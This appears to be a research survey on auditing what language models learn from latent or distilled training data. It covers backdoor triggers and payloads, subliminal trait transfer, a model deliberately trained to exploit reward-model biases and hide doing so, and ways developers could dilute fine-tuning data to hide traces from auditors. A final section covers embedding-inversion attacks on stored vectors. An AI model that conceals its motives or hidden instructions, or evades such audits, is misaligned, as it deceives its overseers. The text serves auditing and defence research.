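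Too much noise could make a preferred answer's vector look worse than the rejected one's. Tao and colleagues prove that, under the best possible reward function, the gap between the new scores is at least the original gap minus an allowance for noise and autoencoder errors. So the labels stay correct when one answer was much better than the other, but a close pair could end up with the wrong label.

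LENS never converts its vectors into text, so it's unknown how well a reader would do on them. But a reader couldn't recover much of the wording of a long answer, because everything in the new vector comes from a code of only 16 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the code holds 256 bits, enough for about 15 tokens from the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, the model used. At best, a reader could recover something like the topic or tone.

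An auditor may not need to decode the synthetic pairs into text. The trained reward model scores ordinary answers, so the auditor can train one model with the pairs and one without, then look for answers the two models score differently.

### Inputs optimised for their effect on training

DASA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, optimises training inputs directly for their effect on the model. It starts with the input vectors of real texts and changes them while the model's weights stay fixed:

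1. It runs a set of reference texts through the model. For each one, it records the hidden state hᵢ at a chosen layer and the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which changing that state would increase the loss fastest.
2. It calculates the weight update that training on the current input vectors Z would produce.
3. It calculates how that update would shift each reference state, written u(hᵢ; Z).
4. It adjusts Z to minimise

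D(Z) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ · u(hᵢ; Z)

where N is the number of reference texts. A negative D means that the update would move the reference states against their gradients, so a small enough training step would lower the loss on the reference texts. Zhang and colleagues repeat this for 60 rounds and apply it at every layer. They also cap the size of the update, because otherwise the optimiser could improve D just by making the update larger.

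Nothing in D rewards readable inputs or keeps them close to the original text. Only the inputs change, and the targets are still the original text's tokens.

D describes only a very small step, so Zhang and colleagues tested the vectors by fine-tuning models on them. The table shows accuracy in percent for two Qwen3 models, using 200 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens from general web text. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MBPP tests short Python programs. All rows except the first are averages of three runs.

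| Training inputs | 8B: MMLU | 8B: GSM8K | 8B: MBPP | 14B: MMLU | 14B: GSM8K | 14B: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.90 | 91.89 | 59.6 | 78.85 | 93.86 | 64.6 |
| Random vectors | 71.8 | 87.9 | 55.2 | 77.9 | 90.1 | 62.6 |
| Original text | 76.97 | 93.93 | 61.8 | 80.89 | 95.91 | 66.8 |
| DASA vectors | 78.09 | 93.78 | 63.0 | 81.15 | 97.12 | 66.6 |

Training with DASA improved on the untrained model by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, but training on ordinary text produced most of that gain. Results with DASA vectors ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.2 points better than results with the original text. Gains were smaller with less data, and with 50 sequences Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 0.15 points on both MMLU and GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues point out that three runs are too few to establish statistical significance, and their main results come from single runs. In one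 such run, the 8B model did slightly better on GSM8K with DASA vectors than with text, but over three runs it did slightly worse.

Random vectors lowered accuracy, so the inputs matter even when the targets are real text. But random vectors destroy the input completely. A closer control would add random noise to the original vectors, equal in size to the optimiser's changes, to show whether the direction of those changes matters.

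### Reading DASA's vectors

Zhang and colleagues decoded one optimised example by projecting each vector to a token. The example came from a word problem about how many hours Ralph watches television in a week. The decoded text still contains "hrs", "Saturdays" and "tv", but also bits of code and words in several scripts. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this text as a faithful account of what the vectors contain, because the projection discards information. With soft prompts, too, the meaning of the tokens closest to the vectors could be unrelated to what the vectors did.

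The targets are a better starting point for an auditor because they contain all of the original text except its first token. The auditor can look up the original input vectors and subtract them from the optimised ones to find exactly what the optimiser changed.

Those differences have no source text, so they are as hard to read as a steering vector. But the auditor could also run both versions through the model, subtract the hidden states at a reader's usual layer, and average over many positions. Contrastive steering vectors are made the same way, and here the optimised inputs would be one set of examples and the originals the other. Readers such as the MAEM and NLAs can often identify the concept behind such vectors when given a list to choose from. They have not been tested on what DASA's optimiser added, and the average would miss changes that differ from one position to the next.

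### Turning distilled examples into words

Earlier research on *dataset distillation* has more to offer on decoding. Its aim is to replace a large dataset with a few synthetic examples that train a model almost as well. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, extended it from images to text. Their method looks for synthetic input vectors x̃ such that one training step on them,

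θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇ℓ(x̃; θ₀),

gives weights θ₁ with a low loss on the real data. Here θ₀ is the starting weights and η the step size. The method can be extended to several steps, and it also optimises the labels.

Training on six synthetic examples of 30 words each raised a network's accuracy at sorting questions into six types from 12.6% to 87.4%, close to the 89.4% it reached with the full dataset. Sucholutsky and Schonlau decoded the examples by replacing each vector with the nearest word. One starts "suburb ports adjacent mountains nearest" and presumably represents questions about places. For film reviews, the negative example repeats words such as "dump", "stupid" and "shoddy". An auditor could often guess the label from such lists, but would learn little else about the task.

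The vectors also contain information about the network they were made for. Examples optimised for one set of starting weights did not train a network well from a different set. Sucholutsky and Schonlau made the examples more general by optimising for many random starts, but this lowered their accuracy. Six question examples reached 69% of the full dataset's accuracy on average, compared with 98% for a fixed start. So part of what looks like noise in a decoded example may be an adjustment to particular weights, which no description of the subject matter would capture.

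Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, make readability part of the search. Their method, GRADMM, looks for synthetic examples S that would push the weights in the same direction as real examples R. It minimises

1 − cos(∇ℓ(S), ∇ℓ(R))

where both gradients are taken at the model's pretrained weights, and in practice only at the last layer. GRADMM alternates between two steps. First it adjusts the input vectors to improve the match. Then it replaces each vector with the nearest token, choosing only from the 200 tokens most likely to follow the preceding text. A penalty that builds up over 30 rounds pulls the vectors towards these tokens. At the end, GRADMM discards examples that no longer fit their label or match the gradient poorly.

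The resulting texts are awkward but readable, such as "Terribly bad and boring to me as a person who values quality content". On film reviews, 68 of them raised the accuracy of Phi, a small language model, from 69.6% to 90.0%. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) offers a reason why so few are enough. The gradient to be matched lies in a few directions associated with the classes, so a handful of examples can reproduce it. For the same reason, we can learn little from these tasks about latent examples that teach something more complicated than a label.

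An auditor could use GRADMM for decoding, with the gradient of the latent examples as the target instead of the gradient of real text. The search would return readable text that trains the model in a similar direction, which is closer to what the auditor wants than the nearest words. But the result would still be ambiguous, because very different texts can give similar gradients, just as different inputs can give similar vectors.

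Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching*, match a longer stretch of training instead of a single gradient. They put two learned vectors before each text in a small set of real texts. They adjust the vectors so that a few training steps on this set bring the weights close to where a full pass over the whole dataset would bring them. A second loss term keeps each vector near a real token. In one product review that the model must classify as negative, a learned vector decoded to "disaster", and in another to "suspected". Yao and colleagues interpret these words as hints towards the right answer. But they show only two examples, and the other decoded tokens are "ask" and an end-of-text marker, which have no obvious connection to the answer.

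Vec2text, which recovers text from an embedding by repeated correction, has also been used to distill text datasets. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Tao et al., a different group from the one behind LENS. The method embeds a dataset, clusters the embeddings, and uses vec2text to turn points that represent the clusters into text. If such a point is an average, the text may match none of the originals, just as the average of two embeddings can decode to a third text. This doesn't matter if the goal is a small, useful training set, but an auditor couldn't treat the output as a sample of the data.

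### Training on the decoded text

The most direct way to test a decoding is to train on it. An auditor trains one copy of a model on the latent examples and another on the decoded text, using the same labels, order and number of steps. If the text contains what the model learns from the vectors, the two copies should behave alike.

Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test in *DiLM*. They used Sucholutsky and Schonlau's method to make five examples per class for BERT, an older language model often used for classification. They trained BERT on these vectors, then on the words nearest to them. They also tested text from their own method, DiLM, which trains a small language model to write useful training examples. Scores are out of 100.

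| Training data | Film-review sentiment | Matching questions | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled vectors | 89.6 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| The same vectors as nearest words | 50.2 | 39.6 | 33.4 |
| Text written by DiLM | 72.5 | 58.8 | 39.7 |
| Full dataset | 92.7 | 89.6 | 86.7 |

On film reviews, BERT scored within about three points as well when trained on ten synthetic examples as when trained on the 67,000 original ones, but it learned almost nothing from the words nearest to those synthetic examples. Guessing would score 50 on the first task and about 33 on the last. However suggestive the words looked, an auditor who read them would have missed the part of the examples that trained the model.

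This result applies to nearest-word decoding, and a better decoding method might have kept more of what the vectors teach. But DiLM's scores suggest there may be a limit to how much text can keep, since its text was written to be good training data and still fell well short of the vectors. The comparison favours the vectors, because the method that produced them also optimised the labels and the size of each training step. Even so, there may be no text of the same length that would teach BERT as much.

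GRADMM's results are more encouraging, but they don't show how much the text lost compared with the vectors. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their restricted choice of tokens with the nearest token from the whole vocabulary, accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.0% to 80.8%. The resulting text was a string of unrelated words, yet training on it still improved on the untrained model's 69.6%, probably because GRADMM had been pulling the vectors towards real tokens throughout. The experiment shows that readable text trained the model better than unreadable text, although the two sets also differed slightly in size.

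Yao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on the vectors, which were made for it, and Llama-2-7B, which can't use those vectors, on the decoded words. Adding the words raised Llama's accuracy from 49.7% to 49.8% on MMLU and from 75.6% to 76.1% on school science questions. To compare the vectors and words directly, they would also have needed to train OPT on the words, with many repeats because the effects are so small.

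Zhang and colleagues compared DASA with GRADMM, but they ran GRADMM without its conversion to tokens. Both methods therefore supplied vectors, so the comparison doesn't test vectors against readable text.

Applying the test to DASA would require care with the baseline. One way to score a decoding is the share of the vectors' benefit that it reproduces:

share = (accuracy with decoded text − baseline) / (accuracy with vectors − baseline)

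Take the MMLU scores of the 8B model, with the untrained model as the baseline. A decoder that returned the original web text unchanged would score

(76.97 − 74.90) / (78.09 − 74.90) ≈ 0.65

The decoder would have revealed nothing about what the optimiser did, even though that looks like a fair success. The baseline should therefore be the model trained on the original text, against which this decoder would score zero. That leaves a gap of 1.1 points to explain, which is measurable because repeated runs varied by only about 0.15 points. On GSM8K, the same vectors did no better than the text, so there is no gain to explain.

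Like adding a steering vector to a model and observing the result, this test covers only the behaviours that the auditor measures.

### When every word is readable

Research on ordinary text suggests that even a perfect decoder, which would let an auditor read every training example in full, would not be enough to show what the examples teach.

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that the paraphrases would have a chosen effect on GPT-2. They call the method Dataset Policy Gradient. In each round, the generator writes a set of paraphrases, D, and a copy of GPT-2 trains on them. Each paraphrase then gets a reward:

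τᵢ = ∂Φ(A(w, D)) / ∂wᵢ, at w = 1

Here A is the whole training process, wᵢ is the weight of paraphrase i in that process, and Φ measures how close the trained model is to the goal. The reward is high if giving paraphrase i more weight would have brought the model closer to the goal.

Thrush and colleagues tried to draw a QR code in a 21 × 21 block of the weights that GPT-2 uses to score tokens. Each weight counted as a black or white pixel, depending on whether training raised or lowered it. After GPT-2 had trained on 98,304 paraphrases, the block formed a QR code that a phone could scan. They ran this experiment only once, but in smaller experiments they also drew the number 67 in 42 weights. The paraphrases used for the 67 looked like normal paraphrases of Wikipedia, so a person reading them would have no reason to suspect that training on them would draw a picture.

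Other goals were easy to see in the text. When the goal was for the trained model to predict German text better, the generator began to write its paraphrases in German, although its instructions didn't mention translation. When the goal was for the model to predict a particular 32-character identifier, the generator learned to write out that identifier. So reading the data can reveal the goal when the simplest way to teach something is to show it, but the QR code had no such connection to words.

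A simplified calculation shows how a large set of examples can teach something that is nearly invisible in each one. Suppose example i pushes the weights by

aᵢ + 0.1b

where b is a direction shared by all the examples and aᵢ is a random direction that differs between them, all of length 1 and with each aᵢ perpendicular to b. A text that reproduces only aᵢ has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the full push, so an auditor would accept it as an excellent match. But over 10,000 examples, the random parts mostly cancel and add up to a length of only about 100, while the shared parts add up to 1,000. The combined effect is almost entirely the part that every decoding left out. An auditor should therefore test the decoded set as a whole, and also average what the decodings fail to explain, since a shared component would stand out in the average.

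Making the QR code required deliberate optimisation against a known model. Cloud et al. found in 2025 that hidden lessons can also arise without such optimisation, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trains only on those numbers. When it is later asked about animals, its answers sometimes show the same enthusiasm for cats.

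*Mechanist* (2026) summarises the standard version, in which researchers remove any output that might be related to the trait and start the student from the same base model as the teacher. The training data is short, plain and readable, but reading it doesn't reveal the trait.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud et al. found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and other researchers have reproduced it in some open models. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* finds it noisy and dependent on context in open models. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training small added matrices instead of all its weights. Even if that is right, the effect would still matter for audits, because LoRA is widely used, including in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with DASA.

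*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) subtracts the original model's hidden states from the student's to examine what the student learned. It concludes that students imitate their teachers at the level of individual activations rather than at a broader level of meaning. If so, a model trained to put the meaning of vectors into words may be poorly suited to describing what students learn, even when given the right vectors.

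### Looking for the lesson instead of the text

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes recover a hidden trait in words by inverting the dataset as a whole. When the teacher is just the base model with an extra instruction, the student in effect learns to act as if it had received that instruction. The paper shows that, in theory, the teacher's outputs are enough to identify the instruction. Its method, SALVE, searches for the instruction and returns a readable prompt. In the standard setting, SALVE reliably found prompts that named the trait, while common text-optimisation methods failed.

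SALVE also found the trait in some datasets even though a student trained on them had not learned it. A positive result therefore shows that the data carries the trait, but not that a particular model will learn it. This is still a useful warning, because Hu and colleagues could sometimes make the trait transfer by changing how they trained the student. The theory covers teachers that received a prompt. It is less clear what SALVE would return for a teacher that acquired its trait through fine-tuning, and no natural prompt would correspond to a QR code in the weights.

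An auditor can also measure the effect of latent examples without decoding them, by using DASA's formula with different reference texts. For example, if the reference texts show a model praising one company and D is negative for the latent examples, a small step of training on those examples would make the model more likely to write such praise. The measurement works on vectors as easily as on text and takes much less compute than a full training run, but it only tests for behaviours the auditor has already thought of.

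The formula can also miss effects that depend on how training proceeds. For a single step of plain gradient descent, D amounts to the dot product of the gradients from the training examples and the reference texts. Thrush and colleagues used rewards based on this kind of dot product to try to make their generator write in another language or produce the identifier, but neither experiment worked. Both succeeded when the calculation accounted for Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. An auditor who knows the training recipe should therefore use it in the calculation. A safer test, if resources allow, is to fine-tune one copy of the model on the latent examples and another on the original text, then compare how they behave.

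## Can inversion uncover the text a model was trained on?

An auditor who has none of the training examples may still have the model from both before and after fine-tuning. The weights differ in many small ways that are hard to interpret. But the auditor can run any text through both models, and the difference between their hidden states is a vector that the auditor can try to put into words.

### Subtracting one model from the other

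Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which needs none of the fine-tuning data:

1. It runs 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models and records the middle layer's hidden states at the first five tokens.
2. It subtracts the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's state and averages the differences over all the texts, separately for each position.
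3. It decodes each average with Patchscopes and lists the tokens the model then considers most likely.
4. It adds each average to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.

For position j, the average is

δⱼ = average of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)] over the 10,000 texts

Averaging across texts cancels most text-specific effects and leaves the shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the input. Like a steering vector, this shift is a difference between two averages and has no source text.

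For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the decoded tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "options", although the 10,000 texts were unrelated to finance. Another Qwen model, from the research on subliminal learning, had picked up a love of cats from training text that consisted only of number sequences. Its decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the shift added, the model mentioned cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The lens revealed a preference that a person reading the number sequences would not have found, but it recovered none of the numbers.

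To measure how informative these results are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the cat lover. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required details, such as the particular false facts.

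| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers to the 20 requests | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens usually reveals the subject of the training text but much less often what the text claimed about it. For the model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one agent described technical cookery writing that emphasized scientific terms, which scored a 3. Talking to the models was sometimes enough. Agents without the lens did very well on the secret-word models, whose replies openly reveal that they are playing a game.

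An auditor may not have access to the model as it was just before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ten models trained on false facts, this time subtracting the states of an earlier version that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. The difference then also included all the effects of chat training. The signs of the false facts became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. If a model was built on a public base model, that base might therefore be enough for the comparison.

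### Why the traces form and how they fade

Minder and colleagues believe that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by always representing cakes, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so elsewhere. They tested this by removing the shift. At each position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's state that lies along δ with the same part of the original model's state:

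h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I is the identity matrix. Without the shift, all three tested models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect from overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse on web text, but it was about as sensitive to replacements along unrelated directions, so its result is inconclusive.

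On this account, more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts weakened the traces considerably. Once half the data was unrelated, the agents' average grade was 2 or lower in every setting. In a small Llama model, the traces disappeared with the first 4,000 texts, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much milder in the other two models.

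Minder and colleagues recommend this mixing to researchers who build test models, because it makes them more like real ones. A developer who wanted to hide the purpose of a fine-tune could easily do the same, and might also do it without meaning to. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces. Training vision-language models for a particular field left weaker traces that were only partly detectable. The 91% therefore applies to models trained on one narrow subject, and an auditor shouldn't expect anything like it from a commercial chatbot.

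### Asking an oracle about diluted training

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation Oracles, which answer questions about hidden states, on models whose fine-tuning data was diluted. Six of these models had learned to give risky advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of the data. The researchers replaced the decoding and steering steps of the Activation Difference Lens with an oracle. The oracle received the same kind of difference vectors and a fixed request to describe what was happening in the text. An agent then formed a hypothesis from the oracle's answer.

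Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the field of the advice. Higher grades required noticing that something was wrong with the model more generally, but most of the six models behaved normally outside their field, so there may have been little more to find. Agents that could only chat with the models did slightly worse. The lens took more effort to use than the oracle because it needed about 100 trial answers per task to find the right steering strength, while the oracle needed no tuning.

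The oracles were trained only on the states of ordinary models, not fine-tuned ones. In the secret-word test, where general chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. As with the cats, the oracle recovered what the model had learned from the fine-tuning text. Searching that text would not have revealed the word, because the text only hints at it.

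Another of their tests shows how easily an auditor could mistake information in the prompt for something the model learned in training. A Llama model receives an encoded instruction along with an ordinary question, follows the instruction, and refuses to reveal it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Fine-tuning had taught the model to decode and conceal such instructions, but the instruction itself was in the prompt.

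Facts stated outright in the training text were harder to recover. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of PersonaQA, the dataset of invented people, and fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 of them. The oracles then read the models' states for a sentence that contained only a person's name. They answered about 14% of questions correctly for the three open models, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. They answered 35% correctly for Claude Haiku 3.5, although extra kinds of oracle training made no clear difference there.

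These scores are better than those of an earlier reader, which Li and colleagues found failed almost completely. But the fine-tuned models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the same people. If a model will repeat what it learned, asking it is far more effective than reading its states. The oracle is more useful when the model has learned to conceal something.

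It is also unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the oracle. The same models dropped to near chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions, so their knowledge may depend on how the question is asked. A state computed from a name alone might not encode a favourite food.

### Triggers and payloads in a model's weights

Some training leaves no constant shift for the Activation Difference Lens to find. An example is training that adds a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The lens would probably miss it because unrelated web texts rarely contain the trigger in their first five tokens.

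An auditor can look in the weights instead. The add-ons that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained to produce hidden words after a trigger were 48 rank-1 LoRAs, the smallest kind. In simplified form, each one adds

(a · h) w

to the residual stream. Here h is the hidden state, a is the read vector, which responds to the trigger, and w is the write vector. An auditor who has the add-on can calculate both vectors without knowing the trigger or running the model.

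The hidden words, or payload, were a short list of related words or phrases. For 32 add-ons the trigger was a word. One, for example, produced "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". For the other 16 the trigger was a three-digit code, such as an authentication number that made the add-on produce phrases about Sleeping Beauty. The training data also included near misses, so that each add-on would respond only to its own trigger. The word add-ons activated on 97.7% of new prompts containing the trigger and 2.0% of ordinary sentences. The number add-ons activated on 95.3% of prompts with the right code and 0.1% of prompts with other codes.

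When the MAEM was given the write vectors of the word-triggered backdoors, 85% of its samples contained a payload word, and 90% were at least about the right subject. For the number-triggered backdoors, only 21% contained a payload word. Those payloads can also be ordinary words, as in the Sleeping Beauty example, so it isn't obvious why they were so much harder to recover. Samples scored against a different add-on's payload matched at most 2% of the time, so chance doesn't explain either figure.

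Triggers matter more to an auditor, because without the trigger no one can make the model show the behaviour. Given the read vectors, the MAEM produced the trigger word in at most 69% of samples and never produced a trigger code. Searching 10 million passages of web text for those closest to the read vector did worse on words, at 49%, but 5% of the retrieved passages contained the code. Three-digit numbers are common on the web, so these few matches might be coincidence. An auditor who found the Sleeping Beauty payload would still not know which code activates it, but could easily try all thousand possibilities.

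The MAEM also found payloads in hidden states. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran prompts containing the trigger through the model with and without the backdoor, and took the difference between the two hidden states at the trigger. At two later layers, which the MAEM had not been trained on, 73% of its samples named the payload of a word-triggered backdoor. This version of the test requires the trigger, and someone who has it could run the model and read the payload in its answer.

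An add-on made of two vectors is also about the easiest possible target. Most fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, so an auditor would first have to choose which directions to read from a very large number.

### From replies in Russian to faulty training pairs

Test models have known secrets, so results can be scored, but someone planted those secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a hidden state in free text, to study problems in Claude Opus 4.6 that nobody had planted.

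Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", as if the model had already concluded that the user was a native Russian speaker writing in English. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which suggests that the mention of vodka did not cause the switch.

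The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero. An NLA that just tended to mention foreign languages would not produce this result.

The early references suggested that someone might have translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the matching answers untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from slight clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

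The NLA showed that the model had inferred a language, but it did not reproduce any of the faulty pairs. The researchers worked out what sort of data could teach a model to make that inference. This kind of inversion is less direct than recovering a text, but it may be more realistic for a model trained on trillions of words, where the auditor's main problem is knowing what to search for. The match between hypothesis and data is strong evidence that the faulty pairs caused the behaviour, though training a model without them would be a better test.

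The researchers also used NLA descriptions to study a fault they call answer thrashing. Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a mathematics problem even though its working repeatedly gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and the NLA helped them investigate this.

Odd behaviour may not come from a particular training text. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and used that answer in its reply. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave the answer, so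 the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

### A hidden motive, found without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks et al. had deliberately misaligned in an earlier study. The model was first trained on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Marks et al. then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

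An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the cause of this behaviour. It succeeded only if it established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon and was exploiting them, not if it merely noticed chocolate in odd places.

Earlier agents had succeeded at this task with sparse autoencoders, but only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been just a complicated way of searching that data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general text alone.

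Agents with the NLA could find the cause even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA across the answer. Some descriptions, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, presented the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. On some prompts, including general questions about hidden goals, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases. It did not reliably improve the agents' results.

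The study's name may have come from the weights of the half of the NLA that writes descriptions, rather than from the hidden state. Both halves started as copies of the misaligned model, which was trained on the invented documents, so a state that represented only "reward-model bias" might have been enough for the describing half to produce the name. This is not necessarily a fault if the aim is to discover what the model was trained on, because the describing half got its knowledge of the study from that model. But it would matter if an auditor took the description as proof that the model was representing the study while it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on the states of an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two sources, since any mention of the study would then come from the describing half.

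The choice of layer provides some evidence that the states mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never attributed them to reward models. They too started from the misaligned model, so memory alone can't explain the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this later depth for the NLAs that tracked progress during training. An auditor who tried only that depth would have found individual biases but not their connection to reward models, and with an unfamiliar model there would be no earlier study to suggest a better layer.

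The NLA's value also depended on which training data the agent had. It improved results for agents with all the data from both stages. It didn't help agents with only the first-stage data, because they found the Oxford documents almost immediately with a keyword search for "reward model". These agents did better than the agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from the second stage and mostly searched there.

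The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a bias they had already noticed to the others. The grading may also have favoured it somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rubric undervalued such evidence, and they adjusted the grader until it agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but an agent that can only talk to the model cannot earn that credit. The benchmark also covers only one model with one hidden motive.

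The compute needed to train an NLA limits how widely auditors can repeat such a search. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and an NLA reads only one layer. The Activation Difference Lens, by comparison, begins by running 50,000 tokens through each of two models. An NLA trained on one version of a model does seem to work on later fine-tuned versions, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. Reusing an NLA would avoid most of the computation, but it might also lose the advantage the NLA had here, because an NLA copied from an earlier version of the model would not have learned the documents the auditor was looking for.

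Anthropic now uses readers of this kind in its own investigations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects hidden states directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest forming hypotheses from NLA descriptions and testing them with other methods, even if those take more resources.

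Anthropic did not have to rely on the NLA to explain the replies in Russian, because it could check the hypothesis against its own training data. An outside auditor usually can't do that, but could write training pairs of the suspected kind, fine-tune a copy of an unaffected model on them, and see whether the copy starts to answer English prompts in other languages. A positive result would show that such data can produce the behaviour, though the model under audit might still have learned it from something else.

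## What does the same technique expose about people's data?

Inversion could help an outside auditor who can't see a company's training data, but it could also expose the people whose texts produced the vectors. How much it exposes about them depends mostly on what an attacker has obtained: a copied database of embeddings, hidden states intercepted between two machines, or vectors that someone has published.

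### A copied vector database

Elaasar and Lopes consider an attacker who has copied stored embeddings, knows which model made them, and can submit texts to that model. They warn that organisations that store only embeddings, to hold less personal data, may be keeping recoverable text without knowing it.

The most direct evidence about identities is still a 2023 test in which Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of the full names in hospital extracts. Elaasar and Lopes have no comparable figure for newer commercial models.

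Some attackers won't know which model made the vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker can query. It needs no matching pairs, only the stolen vectors and a separate set that the attacker makes from other texts. It relies on different models arranging texts in similar ways, so that two sentences close together for one model are usually close for another. The translation of a stolen embedding u is

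F(u) = B(T(A(u)))

where A converts u into a shared representation, T is a network that both models' embeddings pass through, and B converts the result into the known model's format. With no pairs to show the right answer, training relies on indirect tests. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make that impossible. A vector translated there and back should return to where it started, and translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

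On text like the training data, 99% of embeddings translated from GTR-base to IBM's Granite model were closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. On hospital records, the figure was 51% for the same two models and ranged from 1% to 100% across all the model pairs tested.

Jha and colleagues then ranked 2,673 disease descriptions by their similarity to each translated hospital record. When the two embedding models had different architectures, the top ten included at least one correct disease for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. When the models shared an architecture, skipping the translation worked better in every case, and for one pair the top ten included a correct disease for 98% of records. An attacker whose model shares the target model's architecture may therefore not need a translator.

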